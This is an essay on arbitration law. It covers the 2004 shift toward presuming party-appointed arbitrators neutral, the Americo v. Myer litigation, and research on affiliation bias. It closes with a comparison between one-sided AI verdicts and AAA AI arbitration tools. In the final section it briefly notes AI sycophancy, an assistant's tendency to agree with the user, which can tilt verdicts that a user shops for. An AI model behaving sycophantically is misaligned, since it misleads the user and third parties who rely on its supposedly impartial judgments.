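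In 1989, Ayres and the economist Robert Gertner offered a different reason for choosing a default. A default that most people would not want can be useful because it makes somebody reveal information. Suppose a carrier that loses a parcel has to pay only for the losses it could have foreseen, as courts have held since the English case *Hadley v. Baxendale* in 1854. A factory sending its only crankshaft for repair then has a reason to tell the carrier that production will stop until the shaft comes back. The carrier can take more care or charge more. If the carrier had to pay for every loss, the factory could keep quiet, and the carrier would learn what was at stake only after losing the shaft.

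The presumption of neutrality works similarly when one company knows much more about arbitration than the other. Under the 1977 Code, an insurer that wanted partisan appointees could get them if its contract with a small manufacturer didn't mention neutrality. The manufacturer could have asked for neutrals, but it might never have heard of partisan arbitrators. Under the 2004 Code, an insurer that wants partisans has to raise the subject, which takes only a sentence and alerts the manufacturer to the practice.

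This is a better argument for the 2004 presumption than the majoritarian one, because it does not depend on how many companies prefer neutrals. But the insurer can still displace the presumption without informing the manufacturer, by putting its sentence on page 40 of a standard policy, where the manufacturer will not read it. Ayres discussed at length the risk that a party that did not draft the contract may mistakenly agree to replace a default.

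A default that only a minority wants can also be the better one if mistakes under it are less harmful. A company that expected neutrals and faces a partisan has one arbitrator working against it and none for it. Two companies that expected partisans and get neutrals lose the chance to have someone argue for them in private, but neither is at a disadvantage to the other. Ayres, replying in 2002 to a critic of economic theories of contract, acknowledged that the best rule can depend on subtle differences in the parties' costs of contracting. The same must be true of the default for arbitrators, since those costs determine how many companies end up with a default they did not want.

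### Canon IX as an altering rule

Ayres called the rules for replacing a default "altering rules" and defined them as the "necessary and sufficient conditions" for displacing it. Some require particular words, and some offer several ways to displace the default, any of which is enough. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute on sales that American states have adopted, a seller can exclude the implied warranty that goods are fit for ordinary use either by naming that warranty, "merchantability," in the contract or by selling the goods "as is."

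Canon IX also offers several ways to displace its presumption: a written clause, an oral agreement, a set of arbitration rules, a statute, past dealings or a trade custom. None of them requires special words. Ayres also distinguished precise altering rules from standards that leave more to judgment. Canon IX is a standard, since two careful arbitrators could disagree about whether a custom is "well-recognized." He also asked whether one party can displace a default alone or needs everyone's consent, and Canon IX requires everyone's. The parties can also change the altering rule itself, because the whole Code yields to their agreement. For example, a trade association could adopt arbitration rules that make all party-appointed arbitrators partisan unless a contract provides otherwise, which would return its members to something like the 1977 presumption.

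In Ayres's account, the main choice in designing an altering rule is between making it easy to use and preventing mistakes. Requiring a signed statement to make appointees partisan would prevent nearly all the mistakes that Canon IX allows. Helen would only have to look for the statement. But some reinsurers would forget to sign one and get neutral arbitrators that neither side wanted. The sponsors accepted more mistakes to spare established users that risk.

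Lawmakers sometimes deliberately make a default hard to opt out of. Ayres thought these "sticky defaults" could be justified when a contract harms outsiders, or when people need protection from their own choices but a complete ban would go too far. Partisan arbitrators could justify a sticky default if they damage public faith in arbitration, as Justice Pashman believed. The Code's sponsors declared neutrality preferable but made it easy for parties to opt out, which gives little weight to his concern.

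### Why parties keep the default they have

Experiments suggest that the content of a default matters even when everyone knows about it and can change it without expense or effort. *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* reports experiments in which some people chose from a list of options presented equally, while others chose from the same list with one option marked as the status quo. People showed a significant bias toward the marked option across a range of decisions. The size of the bias varied with the strength of a person's preference and the number of alternatives.

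In *Inertia and Preference in Contract Negotiation*, Korobkin (1998) applied the idea to the default rules of contract law. In his experiments on individual decisions, people valued a contract term more merely because it was the default, even when changing it involved no bargaining cost. He suggested that they feared regretting a change they had made themselves. He argued that this bias alters both the usual predictions about when parties will bargain around a default and the advice lawmakers should follow. *Switching the Default Rule* (Sunstein 2002) reports a similar effect in a survey of law students about vacation time. A default can lead employees to value a right more because they started out with it.

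The bias makes the majoritarian approach harder to apply to arbitrators. Reinsurance lawyers who praised partisan appointees in 2003 had worked under a presumption of partisanship for 25 years. Their reasons may be good, but some of their attachment could have come from the default. The same could be true of a lawyer today who finds neutral appointees natural. A survey of companies' preferences would partly measure which version of the Code they were used to.

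Experiments with students and other individuals are also an uncertain guide to how companies behave when they negotiate through lawyers. A reinsurer that arbitrates every year has a strong preference and knows how to act on it, so it is probably less biased toward the default. A company that signs one arbitration clause in a decade may keep the default because it doesn't know there is one, rather than because it is attached to it.

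### A worked example with 100 silent contracts

A panel is lopsided, or *mixed*, if one party's appointee acts as a neutral and the other's as a partisan. A simple model with invented numbers shows when the 2004 presumption is likely to prevent mixed panels and when it could cause them. Suppose 100 pairs of companies have draft contracts that provide for party-appointed arbitrators but don't mention neutrality. In 50 pairs, both companies expect neutral appointees. In 30, both expect partisans. In the other 20, one expects neutrals and the other expects partisans.

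Under the 1977 Code, an appointee could do whatever her party expected, because Canon VII permitted a non-neutral arbitrator to be predisposed but did not require it. If every appointee does what her party expects, the 20 pairs of parties with different expectations will each get a mixed panel, and every arbitrator on those panels will have complied with the Code.

Suppose that, under the 2004 Code, half of all appointees know about Canon IX and the other half do what their party expects. To isolate the effect of the presumption, this example leaves out the duty to report for now and assumes that appointees who know the canon quietly serve as neutrals unless the contract provides for partisans. In the 20 pairs with different expectations, the appointee whose party wants a partisan has an even chance of knowing that she must be neutral, so the number of mixed panels among these pairs falls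 from 20 to 10.

The presumption also creates a new source of mixed panels among the 30 pairs of companies in which both expect partisans. Some of these pairs will add a clause providing for partisans before they sign. Suppose the value they place on having partisans is spread evenly between nothing and $10,000, and negotiating the clause costs $2,000. Then 80 percent of them, or 24 pairs, will add it. In the other six, there is an even chance that exactly one of the two appointees knows about Canon IX, so three of the six get a mixed panel that neither company wanted, bringing the total number of mixed panels to 13.

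If the clause costs $8,000, only six of the 30 pairs add it. The other 24 produce 12 mixed panels, and the total rises to 22, slightly more than under the 1977 Code. Drafting a single sentence should cost far less than $8,000, but a company may be reluctant to bring up future disputes while trying to close a deal, and the other side may ask for something in return.

The table repeats the calculation for different expectations.

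| Pairs that both expect neutrals | Pairs that both expect partisans | Pairs that differ | Mixed panels, 1977 | Mixed panels, 2004, clause costs $2,000 | Mixed panels, 2004, clause costs $8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 11 | 14 |
| 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 13 | 22 |
| 10 | 70 | 20 | 20 | 17 | 38 |

The presumption alone works well when few pairs of parties want partisan arbitrators or when those that do can easily provide for them, but badly when most pairs want them and changing the default is expensive. If both parties in every pair had the same expectations, the 1977 Code would produce no mixed panels, and the new presumption could only add some.

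The general formula is short. Let *s* be the number of pairs with different expectations, *u* the number that both expect partisans but have not displaced the presumption, and *k* the share of appointees who know about Canon IX. The chance that exactly one of two appointees knows is 2*k*(1 − *k*), so the 2004 presumption produces

*s*(1 − *k*) + 2*uk*(1 − *k*)

mixed panels, compared with *s* under the 1977 Code. Provided that some appointees know the canon, the 2004 presumption produces fewer whenever 2*u*(1 − *k*) is less than *s*. In the example, where *k* is one half, this means that it produces fewer as long as *u* is smaller than *s*.

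If nine in ten appointees knew about Canon IX, the worst figure in the table would fall from 38 to about 12, and if all of them knew, there would be no mixed panels. This supports Holtzmann's request that the sponsors educate everyone the Code covered.

The duty to report changes the result further, because if Helen knows about Canon IX and raises the question at the first meeting, it no longer matters whether Omar had heard of it. If both companies want partisans, they can say so then, but if only one does, both appointees must be neutral. As long as the parties answer honestly and the appointees respect the result, a mixed panel can arise only where the companies' expectations differ and neither appointee knows the canon. With half of the appointees informed, that happens in a quarter of the 20 pairs, or five cases in every row of the table, whatever a clause costs.

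In this model, the duty to report therefore prevents more mixed panels than the reversal of the presumption does. The 1977 Code had no such duty, and the sponsors could have added one while keeping the old presumption. The result would have been slightly worse, because a presumption of neutrality requires both appointees to be neutral, while the old presumption only permitted them to be partisan. A company that learned at the first meeting that its opponent's appointee was partisan would still have had to tell its own appointee to act the same way.

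The model leaves out some things that would change the figures. Canon VII required an announcement before private talks, which would have warned some opponents in time, so 20 is probably too high for the 1977 Code. On the other hand, some appointees whose parties expected neutrals may have used the permission to be partisan anyway. Under the 2004 Code, a company that had expected partisan appointees could deny this at the first meeting because its opponent's appointee was the better advocate. Both appointees would then have to be neutral, and the opponent would lose the partisan panel it had counted on.

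The duty to report is likely to work best in cases that the AAA administers because, according to CCBJ, its arbitrators sign an oath to abide by the Code. Arbitrators are less likely to know the Code in reinsurance cases that no institution administers, so the duty is likely to work worst there. This does little harm when both parties are established reinsurers, because they usually expect the same kind of panel. It is most likely to hurt an outsider that has signed a reinsurer's standard clause, appoints a fair-minded arbitrator, and learns too late that its opponent's appointee has been taking sides.

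## Courts, arbitration rules and arbitrators' behavior after 2004

Under the 2004 Code, a party-appointed arbitrator should normally be neutral, but the Code itself gives nobody the power to remove one who isn't. Arbitration rules can provide that power. For example, parties who adopt the AAA's commercial rules make them part of their contract, which lets the AAA disqualify an arbitrator who doesn't meet the standard. The AAA had already changed those rules in 2003 to presume that party-appointed arbitrators are neutral.

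### The AAA's commercial rules

Two opinions in a Texas case describe the rules before and after the change. Justice Brown (2014), in *Americo Life, Inc., Americo Financial Life and Annuity Insurance Company*, quoted the 1996 edition, under which a party could not have an arbitrator chosen solely by the other side disqualified for partiality unless the parties had agreed otherwise. Under the 2003 edition, every arbitrator must be impartial and independent, and the AAA can disqualify one who is not. Justice Johnson, dissenting, explained that when each side names an arbitrator, both must meet that standard unless the parties have "specifically agreed" that they are to be non-neutral.

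| Edition | Party-appointed arbitrators | Where the rule appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Open to challenge for partiality only if the parties agree | Sections 12 and 19 |
| 2003 | Impartial and independent unless the parties specifically agree otherwise | R-12 and R-17 |
| 2013 | Same as 2003 | R-13 and R-18 |
| 2022 | Same as 2003 | R-14 and R-19 |

According to the law firm Reed Smith, the last renumbering happened because the AAA inserted a new rule R-8 on combining cases and adding parties, which raised the number of each later rule by one. The renumbering did not affect neutrality.

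The AAA's rules make it harder to opt out of neutrality than Canon IX does, and they leave an appointee much less room to decide for herself that she may be partisan. Canon IX lets her consider the parties' past dealings only if the contract and the chosen rules leave the question of neutrality open. The AAA's rules answer that question by requiring neutrality when the contract doesn't mention it. If two textile companies have been through three arbitrations with openly partisan appointees, and their next contract adopts the AAA's rules without mentioning neutrality, their new appointees must be neutral.

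Companies that want partisan arbitrators also have to follow new editions of the AAA rules, because the filing date decides which edition governs a case, even if the contract is decades old. Foley's *Summary of Changes to AAA Commercial Arbitration Rules* (2013) notes that the 2013 edition applied to cases filed on or after October 1 of that year, while earlier cases stayed under the June 2010 edition.

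The latest edition took effect on September 1, 2022. The American Arbitration Association's *NEW! AAA 2022 Commercial Arbitration Rules and Mediation Procedures* (2022) describes two years of work by an internal group that drew on surveys of parties and other sources. It mentions confidentiality, consolidation, civility and technology. The presumption of neutrality did not change. Few of the AAA's users were probably pressing to restore the old presumption by then, although companies that preferred partisan arbitrators may have been arbitrating elsewhere.

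The AAA also treats the Code as binding on its own arbitrators. It promises in its *Panel Ethics and Guidelines* to evaluate them regularly and to investigate any complaint about their impartiality. An arbitrator who wants more AAA appointments therefore risks losing them by quietly taking sides. That risk matters less to a retired executive whom a company has appointed once and who never expects to serve again.

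### Neutral appointees in state law

State arbitration statutes have not generally adopted a presumption of neutrality. The Revised Uniform Arbitration Act (2000), a model statute that states can enact, lets the arbitration agreement determine who must be neutral. It requires every arbitrator, partisan or not, to disclose known facts that a reasonable person would think likely to affect impartiality. But a direct and material interest in the outcome, or an existing and substantial relationship with a party, disqualifies an arbitrator only if the agreement requires that arbitrator to be neutral.

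The Act makes the same distinction after an award. Corruption or prejudicial misconduct by any arbitrator is a ground for setting the award aside. Evident partiality is a ground only if the arbitrator was "appointed as a neutral arbitrator." If such an arbitrator has concealed a substantial relationship with a party, the court presumes evident partiality.

The Code's presumption can therefore matter in court, even though its sponsors said it created no new ground for judicial review. For example, a supplier in a state with this statute might lose an arbitration under a contract that never mentioned neutrality, then learn that the buyer's appointee had been working for the buyer all along. The supplier must first persuade the court that the contract required that appointee to be neutral. The Code would have counted against the supplier in 1990, but the supplier can now cite it as evidence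 that a contract silent on neutrality ordinarily calls for neutral arbitrators. The court may find that persuasive or ignore it.

Some states have their own ethics codes for arbitrators. The Alabama Center for Dispute Resolution's *Arbitrator Code of Ethics* reproduces the 2004 text, with a note that a commission of the state's supreme court adopted it on March 4, 2005, for arbitrators registered on the state's roster.

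The Supreme Court of North Carolina's *North Carolina Canons of Ethics for Arbitrators*, which took effect in October 1999, adapts the 1977 Code, mostly by cutting words and changing "should" to "shall." Its Canon VII gives non-neutral arbitrators nearly the same freedoms as the 1977 version did. But the drafters left out the 1977 statement that party-appointed arbitrators are presumed non-neutral, so the canons do not settle which arbitrators are non-neutral.

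In 2000, a party-appointed arbitrator in North Carolina whose contract did not specify whether she had to be neutral would naturally have consulted the 1977 Code and concluded that she could be partisan. An arbitrator who consults the current Code will find that it presumes neutrality. The practical effect of the state's canons has therefore probably reversed, although their wording has not changed.

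The North Carolina canons prevail over the AAA/ABA Code where the two conflict, except for some rules on disclosure and payment. Arbitrators must first try to follow both, however, and they usually can, so the careful course is to follow the stricter text. For example, a non-neutral arbitrator who stops talking to the party that appointed her once the case is submitted, as the 2004 Code requires, does not violate the state's canons, which permit but do not require her to continue.

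South Carolina's *Code of Ethics for Arbitrators* keeps most of the 1977 text but not its presumption that party-appointed arbitrators are non-neutral. The state last amended the code in May 2021, and it now mentions online dispute resolution, but it retains the rule against soliciting appointments that had set off the national review in the 1990s. It has no canon on party-appointed arbitrators, so all arbitrators have the same duties, including the ban on discussing a case with one side alone unless the parties or their rules allow it. Without such permission, a party-appointed arbitrator in South Carolina has less freedom than a non-neutral arbitrator under either version of the national Code.

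### An old contract under the new rules

A dispute between the insurer Americo and a businessman named Robert Myer put Howard Holtzmann's fear of lawsuits over silent contracts to the test.

In 1998 Myer and his company sold Americo a group of insurance companies. Americo paid part of the price upfront and promised more later, depending on how the businesses performed. Disputes over the later payments would go to three arbitrators, one chosen by each side and the third by those two. Each had to be a "knowledgeable, independent businessperson or professional", and the AAA's commercial rules would govern the proceedings. The contract did not say whether the party-appointed arbitrators could be partisan, but the AAA rules at the time allowed it.

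Americo demanded arbitration in 2005, two years after the AAA began presuming party-appointed arbitrators neutral, and appointed Ernest Figari. Myer objected that he had never agreed to a non-neutral arbitrator, and the AAA disqualified Figari for partiality. It also disqualified Americo's second choice. The third served without objection, and the panel unanimously awarded Myer just over $26 million.

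Americo asked a Texas court to throw out the award, arguing that the AAA had wrongly removed Figari. The trial court agreed. The court of appeals reversed because it thought Americo had waived the objection. The Texas Supreme Court rejected that reasoning in 2011, and the court of appeals then reversed again, this time because it read the contract as requiring impartial arbitrators. In June 2014 the Texas Supreme Court sided with Americo, five to four, and Myer lost his award nearly ten years after the arbitration began.

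Brown, for the majority, reasoned as follows:

1. Arbitrators get their power from the parties' agreement, so a panel formed in some other way has no authority over the dispute.
2. "Independent" does not mean "impartial."
3. In 1998 trade practice and the AAA's rules both presumed that party-appointed arbitrators were partisan. Parties who wanted something else would have asked for more than independence.
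4. Outside rules fill gaps in a contract. Here there was no gap, because the parties had listed the qualifications they wanted and impartiality was not among them.
5. The AAA therefore had no right to remove Figari for partiality, and the panel that sat without him had no authority to make an award.

The fourth step divided the court. Johnson accepted that "independent" and "impartial" mean different things, and nobody disputed that the 2003 edition of the rules applied. But he saw no conflict between a contract that required independence and a rule that added impartiality, since an arbitrator could easily satisfy both. He also reasoned that the parties knew how to depart from the AAA's rules, because their contract adopted them "except that" each side would have certain rights to obtain evidence, yet it made no exception for partisan arbitrators.

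Brown could not imagine that the parties had agreed to let the AAA change their terms later. Johnson thought they had. The best evidence for Johnson's view was the first section of the 1996 rules, which provided that amendments would apply in the form in force when a party demanded arbitration.

Johnson has the stronger case on the wording of the contract. Brown also defines conflict too broadly. The same AAA rule requires arbitrators to act diligently and in good faith. The parties did not list that requirement either, yet it would be strange to conclude that Americo's appointee could act in bad faith. Brown might reply that good faith is a duty of conduct and not a qualification, but the same could be said of impartiality.

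The majority is more persuasive about what the parties probably expected. A company that wanted a partisan arbitrator under AAA rules in 1998 had no reason to write that into the contract, because it got one by default. After 2003 it needed a specific agreement, and by then it was too late to get one from an opponent who stood to gain by refusing. Whether that is unfair depends on whether a company that leaves a default alone accepts the default as it stands at signing, as Brown assumed, or as it stands when a dispute arises. Johnson could cite a clause that specified the later date. Few people read such clauses, but sophisticated parties to a deal worth tens of millions of dollars could be expected to.

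Figari's removal may well not have changed the result, a question Brown did not address. All three arbitrators ruled for Myer, including the one Americo had appointed, and two votes would have been enough. A similar unanimous vote led the court to uphold the award in the Rhode Island case about the arbitrator who charged a share of the winnings. The Texas majority, however, regarded the defect as a lack of authority, which a fair outcome cannot cure.

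Myer petitioned the U.S. Supreme Court for review. The docket of *Robert L. Myer, et al., Petitioners v. Americo Life, Inc., et al* (2014) shows that Americo at first declined to respond and that the Court then asked it to. The Court refused to hear the case, as Graham (2015) reported in *U.S. Supreme Court Denies Certiorari after Texas High Court Overturns $26 Million*, and so did not rule on the merits.

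Holtzmann correctly predicted that the change would lead to litigation over contracts that were silent on neutrality. He expected the worst trouble in arbitrations that no institution administered, but the AAA administered the one between Americo and Myer. Myer raised the question of neutrality as soon as Americo named Figari, and a court overturned the AAA's answer years later. Holtzmann also recommended educating arbitrators and companies, but that would have done little for a contract signed five years before the rules changed.

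Fewer contracts remain that were signed under the old presumption but would be arbitrated under the new one. The decision still matters to drafters, because a Texas court may treat the omission of impartiality as deliberate if a contract lists other qualifications for arbitrators. Brown's third step is weaker for a contract signed today, because the AAA's rules now presume neutrality. His fourth step depends less on when the contract was signed. Companies that want neutral appointees can avoid the argument by requiring arbitrators to be "independent and impartial."

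### What courts require of accepted partisans

The 2004 presumption has sometimes applied without difficulty. The American Bar Association and College of Commercial Arbitrators cite *H&R Block Tax Services v. Wild*, a 2011 federal district court decision. Each side had appointed one of the three arbitrators, but all three served as neutrals because of the Code's presumption.

Other judges still describe party-appointed arbitrators much as they did before 2004. In 2007 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for part of the Midwest, referred to an industry custom under which party-appointed arbitrators are frequently not expected to be neutral. Brown quoted that remark in *Americo* and wrote, in the present tense, that each party's arbitrator ordinarily advocates for the party that appointed him. Neither he nor Johnson mentioned the 2004 Code. They argued about the contract and the AAA's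 rules, which courts usually look at first.

Once a court concludes that the parties accepted partisan arbitrators, it requires much less than neutrality from them. The leading decision is *Sphere Drake v. All American Life* (2002), in which Judge Easterbrook wrote that parties may agree to have interested arbitrators. According to Byrne, the trial judge had vacated the award after treating the insurer Sphere Drake as a former client of the arbitrator it appointed, although a Sphere Drake subsidiary had hired and paid the arbitrator. The Seventh Circuit reversed.

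The same court interpreted a contractual limit on partisan arbitrators in *Trustmark v. John Hancock* (2011). The two insurers had agreed that their arbitrators would be "disinterested." John Hancock appointed the same person in two arbitrations between them, and Trustmark objected to the second appointment because he already knew confidential details from the first case. A trial judge stopped the second arbitration. The Seventh Circuit reversed again, holding that a disinterested arbitrator is one with no financial or other personal stake in the outcome, and that knowing about the earlier case did not give him such a stake.

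*Trustmark* and *Americo* show that requiring an arbitrator to be "independent" or "disinterested" does not by itself bar him from taking sides. Judges have held that an "independent" arbitrator may do so if he has no forbidden tie to the party that appointed him, and that a "disinterested" one may if he has nothing of his own to gain.

In *Certain Underwriting Members of Lloyds of London v. Florida* (2018), a reinsurance case, the insurer's appointee did not properly disclose his close business connections with people who ran the company. The trial judge vacated the award for evident partiality. The Second Circuit held that the judge had applied too strict a standard, because in reinsurance the parties expect their appointees to take their side. It sent the case back, requiring the losing side to show either that the undisclosed relationship violated the contract's requirement of a disinterested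 arbitrator, for instance because he stood to profit from the award, or that his partiality affected the award to the losing side's detriment.

The second route is hard to prove because a partisan would presumably argue for his side whether or not he had hidden something. The court's approach resembles Rhode Island's requirement of a link between the misconduct and the award and is far from New Jersey's stricter rule. Under this approach, a partisan has little to fear in court from poor disclosure, although the 2004 Code requires him to make the same disclosures as a neutral.

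When a party-appointed arbitrator was supposed to be neutral, the winner cannot argue that both sides knew they were getting a partisan, and a court may apply the ordinary test of evident partiality. The presumption of neutrality therefore changes what the loser has to prove, but the loser is often still left without a remedy. In *Frisch's Restaurants v. Fortney & Weygandt*, a 2008 Ohio appeal summarized by the American Bar Association and College of Commercial Arbitrators, an arbitrator had received two referrals from one side's law firm before the case and three more while it was pending. He should have disclosed them under the Code, but the court upheld the award because his silence did not amount to extensive impropriety.

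### Whether a duty of neutrality changes judgment

None of this shows that arbitrators who are told to be neutral judge differently from those who may be partisan. In *Americo*, the AAA removed the company's first two appointees and the third then voted against the company, which may suggest a difference. But Myer, the opposing party, may simply have had a strong case, and openly partisan arbitrators sometimes vote against the side that appointed them.

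*Affiliation Bias in Arbitration* (Sergio Puig and Anton Strezhnev, 2017) reports survey experiments in which arbitration professionals from around the world tended to favor the side that had appointed them in a hypothetical dispute. Participants were told at random that one party or the other had appointed them, so any consistent difference between the groups' decisions must have come from the appointment. Records of past awards are weaker evidence of this effect because parties choose their arbitrators. If buyers' appointees vote for buyers, the appointment may have swayed them, or buyers may have picked people who already thought as they did.

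This is better evidence of bias than anything available to the people who debated the Code. Justice Clifford had argued from common sense that every appointee leans toward the appointing party, and the experiment supports him. It found the bias among international arbitrators, who generally work under rules that require all arbitrators to be independent, so a professional norm of neutrality evidently does not remove it.

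The result may overstate or understate bias on a real panel. Someone answering a questionnaire has no colleagues to convince and no reputation at risk, which could make her careless about bias. But a real appointee receives a fee from the appointing party, may hope for another appointment, and may have met the party's lawyers, all of which would probably strengthen her bias.

The larger gap is that Puig and Strezhnev did not test the 2004 reversal itself. They varied who had made the appointment but did not compare people told to be neutral with people told they could be partisan, so their finding cannot show how much the instruction to be neutral helps. An experiment to measure that would need four groups. Half the participants would believe the claimant had appointed them and half would believe the respondent had. Within each half, some would be told to be neutral and others that they could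 favor their side.

Puig and Strezhnev's findings are compatible with an instruction to be neutral removing most of the bias or little of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the claim is for $400,000. Participants allowed to be partisan award an average of $260,000 if the claimant appointed them and $140,000 if the respondent did, a gap of $120,000. If those told to be neutral award averages of $220,000 and $180,000, the gap is $40,000. The instruction would then have removed two thirds of the bias, and the presumption of neutrality would be well worth having. If the second gap were $110,000, the presumption would mostly give the third arbitrator a false sense of security.

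No published experiment appears to have made that comparison with arbitrators, and no study appears to compare American party-appointed arbitrators before and after 2004. One obstacle is that most commercial awards never become public. The AAA could get further than an outside researcher by counting how often party-appointed arbitrators dissented in favor of their own side in cases filed shortly before and shortly after its 2003 rules took effect. Fewer such dissents afterward would suggest that the new rule had made a difference, unless companies had responded by choosing different people or settling different cases.

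The finding on affiliation bias supports CPR's screened selection more directly than it supports a duty of neutrality. Screened selection withholds the information that shifted the participants' decisions, while an arbitrator under a duty of neutrality still has that information and is expected to disregard it.

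## When an AI chosen by one person resembles a party-appointed arbitrator

A person who asks an AI assistant who is right in a quarrel has picked the judge without the other side's input, as a company does when it appoints its own arbitrator. The other side has similar reasons to worry in both cases. The company may have chosen the arbitrator for her sympathies, and it pays her fee. The user may have chosen the assistant because he likes its answers, he usually tells it only his version of events, and he can switch to another assistant at any time.

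The analogy is limited because an assistant's opinion binds nobody, whereas courts enforce the award that an arbitrator helps to make. The assistant also usually works alone, while an arbitrator has two colleagues who hear the same evidence and can outvote her. Unlike an arbitrator, who may hope for another appointment, the assistant has no career, although the company that sells it wants to keep its customers. The American Arbitration Association and American Bar Association wrote their Code for "persons who have the power to decide". Most AI assistants are not persons and do not have that power.

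The Code's rules therefore don't apply to AI systems, but one reason behind them may still apply. A presumption of neutrality protects people who did not choose the decision-maker. How much they need that protection depends on what the AI is doing.

### Four roles in one dispute

Suppose a homeowner named Alan refuses to pay a roofer named Beth the last $20,000 of her bill because the new roof leaks. An AI system could play four roles in their dispute.

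The AI could be Alan's advocate, drafting his letters or negotiating with Beth for him. It could be his adviser, telling him privately how strong his case is. It could be a one-sided judge if Alan asked it for a verdict and sent that to Beth as a reason to accept less money. Or it could be a joint decider if Alan and Beth agreed to submit the dispute to it.

The AAA now sells products for two of these roles. Its Resolution Simulator, announced in March 2026, fills the adviser role. LawNext's *American Arbitration Association Launches Resolution Simulator, Expanding Its AI Arbitrator Tool* (2026) describes it as a tool that lets one party to a commercial or construction dispute submit documents and receive a simulated, nonbinding decision. According to the AAA's *Resolution Simulator Overview*, that party supplies the materials for both sides, and no human arbitrator reviews the result.

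The AAA's other product, the AI Arbitrator, decides disputes for both parties. It uses the same analytical framework as the simulator, but *The AAA AI Arbitrator* warns that confusing the two "creates expectations neither tool is designed to meet." Wolters Kluwer's *The Neutral in the Machine?* similarly distinguishes single-party simulations from SCC Express, a service of the Stockholm arbitration institute that assesses a dispute when both parties agree to refer it.

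The line is easy to cross. Alan could turn private advice into a one-sided verdict by forwarding it to Beth.

### The AAA's AI Arbitrator

The AAA and its international division, the ICDR, opened the AI Arbitrator to construction disputes in November 2025. At first it took only two-party cases that an arbitrator could decide on documents alone, according to the AAA's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) reports that the AAA trained the system on more than 1,500 past construction awards. It now takes commercial cases too, but they must still have two parties and no live testimony. The AAA's *Release Notes* for July 2026 add that it handles only claims for money and cannot produce a binding award in California.

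Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the claimant pays $2,500, which covers the human arbitrator's fee and the AAA's costs. The respondent then has ten business days to agree to the procedure. If he refuses, the AAA refunds the money, and if the contract requires AAA arbitration, the case goes through the ordinary process. If he agrees, both sides submit their arguments and evidence and can comment on the AI system's summaries.

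The system also picks a human arbitrator from the AAA's roster. He must disclose anything that might raise reasonable doubts about his impartiality, and the AAA replaces him if either side objects that he is biased. The system drafts an award, which he can approve, edit or rewrite before signing it.

It is uncertain how much the human arbitrator decides. Under the rules, the parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI, while the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* assures them that a human always decides the outcome. The parties never see the draft, so they cannot tell how much he changed. The award is normally due within five business days of the deadline for their comments. Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* criticized the AAA for publishing no firm guidance on how thoroughly he must review the case. An arbitrator who signed drafts without studying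 them would in effect be delegating the decision, which Canon V of the Code forbids. Because neither side chose him, this would be carelessness rather than favoritism toward the party that appointed him.

Other providers also combine an AI arbitrator with human review. ADR Chambers (2026), a Canadian company, launched an AI arbitrator for small claims in August, and one of its human arbitrators reviews each award before the parties receive it.

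### The five-point comparison

| | Power to bind others | Opposing appointee | Neutral third member | Other side's consent | Who pays, and who can replace the decider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party-appointed arbitrator | One vote of three on an enforceable award | Yes | Yes | Yes, to the type of panel | The appointing party pays but cannot dismiss her at will |
| AI advocate | None | Often | No | Needed only for a deal | The user |
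| AI adviser | None | No | No | Not needed | The user |
| AI as one-sided judge | None in law, sometimes a good deal in practice | Rarely | No | Usually missing | The user |
| AI as joint decider | Yes, if the parties chose a binding award and a human signs it | None; both sides address the same decider | A human arbitrator whom neither side picked | Yes | In the AAA's version, the claimant pays and either side can object to the human |

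An AI judge chosen by one side of a dispute has the fewest checks on its influence. A partisan arbitrator faces an opposing appointee who can answer her and a third arbitrator who can reject her argument, but the person on the other side of an AI's judgment may have only a printout of it. An AI that both people choose to decide the dispute is more like the third arbitrator than a party-appointed one.

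The power to replace the decision-maker matters more than who pays. The claimant alone pays to open a case with the AI Arbitrator, but paying gives him no control over the result. Under the Code, an arbitrator must withdraw if all the parties ask, but the party that appointed her cannot dismiss her on its own when she seems likely to rule against it. An AI user, however, can discard an answer he dislikes and ask again.

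### What one person may ask for alone

Under the 2004 Code, a company cannot release its own appointee from neutrality without the other side's agreement. An AI user acting alone can usually make the assistant partisan by typing "argue my side." In Ayres's vocabulary for default rules, that request displaces whatever balance the assistant started with.

Letting one person choose an AI without the other's consent is mostly harmless when the AI is openly an advocate. If Alan has an AI draft a letter making Beth an offer, she will still read the letter as Alan's and discount it accordingly. She can refuse the offer, answer it herself, or ask her own assistant to reply. If Alan needed her consent to use the AI, she could stop him from getting help with his letter.

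This assumes that Beth can represent herself well. If Alan has an excellent assistant and Beth writes her replies after ten hours on a roof, she may give up a good claim, and there is no third arbitrator to notice. Making Alan's assistant neutral would be a poor solution, because the same rule would take help away from a tenant whose landlord has a lawyer. A duty of honesty fits better. Canon X lets a partisan arbitrator take sides but not knowingly mislead her colleagues, and an AI advocate could work under a similar limit. It could leave out facts that help Beth, but it could not invent a roof inspection.

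A verdict that Alan presents as impartial is different, because Beth may give it more weight if she thinks nobody has taken a side. Even a strictly neutral assistant can't prevent this if Alan controls the questions.

Suppose, for example, that the wording of Alan's question can change the assistant's verdict, and that the assistant finds for him 70 percent of the time if his case is strong and 30 percent of the time if it is weak. Beth initially thinks his case is equally likely to be strong or weak. If Alan asked once and got a favorable verdict, she should think there is a 70 percent chance that his case is strong.

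But suppose Alan was willing to ask up to five times, in different words, and send Beth any verdict in his favor. The chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8 percent, if his case is strong, and 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent, if it is weak. A favorable verdict is now weak evidence, and Beth should raise her estimate only to about 55 percent. If she doesn't know about the other attempts, she will still put it at 70 percent. Five answers from one system would not be fully independent, which would weaken this effect, though sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, would strengthen it.

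A rule to protect Beth is easier to justify when the verdict looks official. The AAA calls its simulator "Neutral by Design", which describes how the system treats the materials it receives. If Beth saw a simulated decision with the AAA's name on it, she might not guess that Alan had supplied her side of the case. The rule could still seem condescending, because she is an adult who can ignore the verdict and may know whose assistant produced it, but that objection is more convincing when both parties are experienced companies.

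When both parties ask the AAA's AI Arbitrator for an advisory award, they must agree not to cite it as evidence in any other proceeding. An opinion that only Alan requested deserves even less authority. At a minimum, he should send Beth the whole exchange, including his questions and any earlier answers. It would be better to let her add her account before he asks.

### A couple, a manager and two companies

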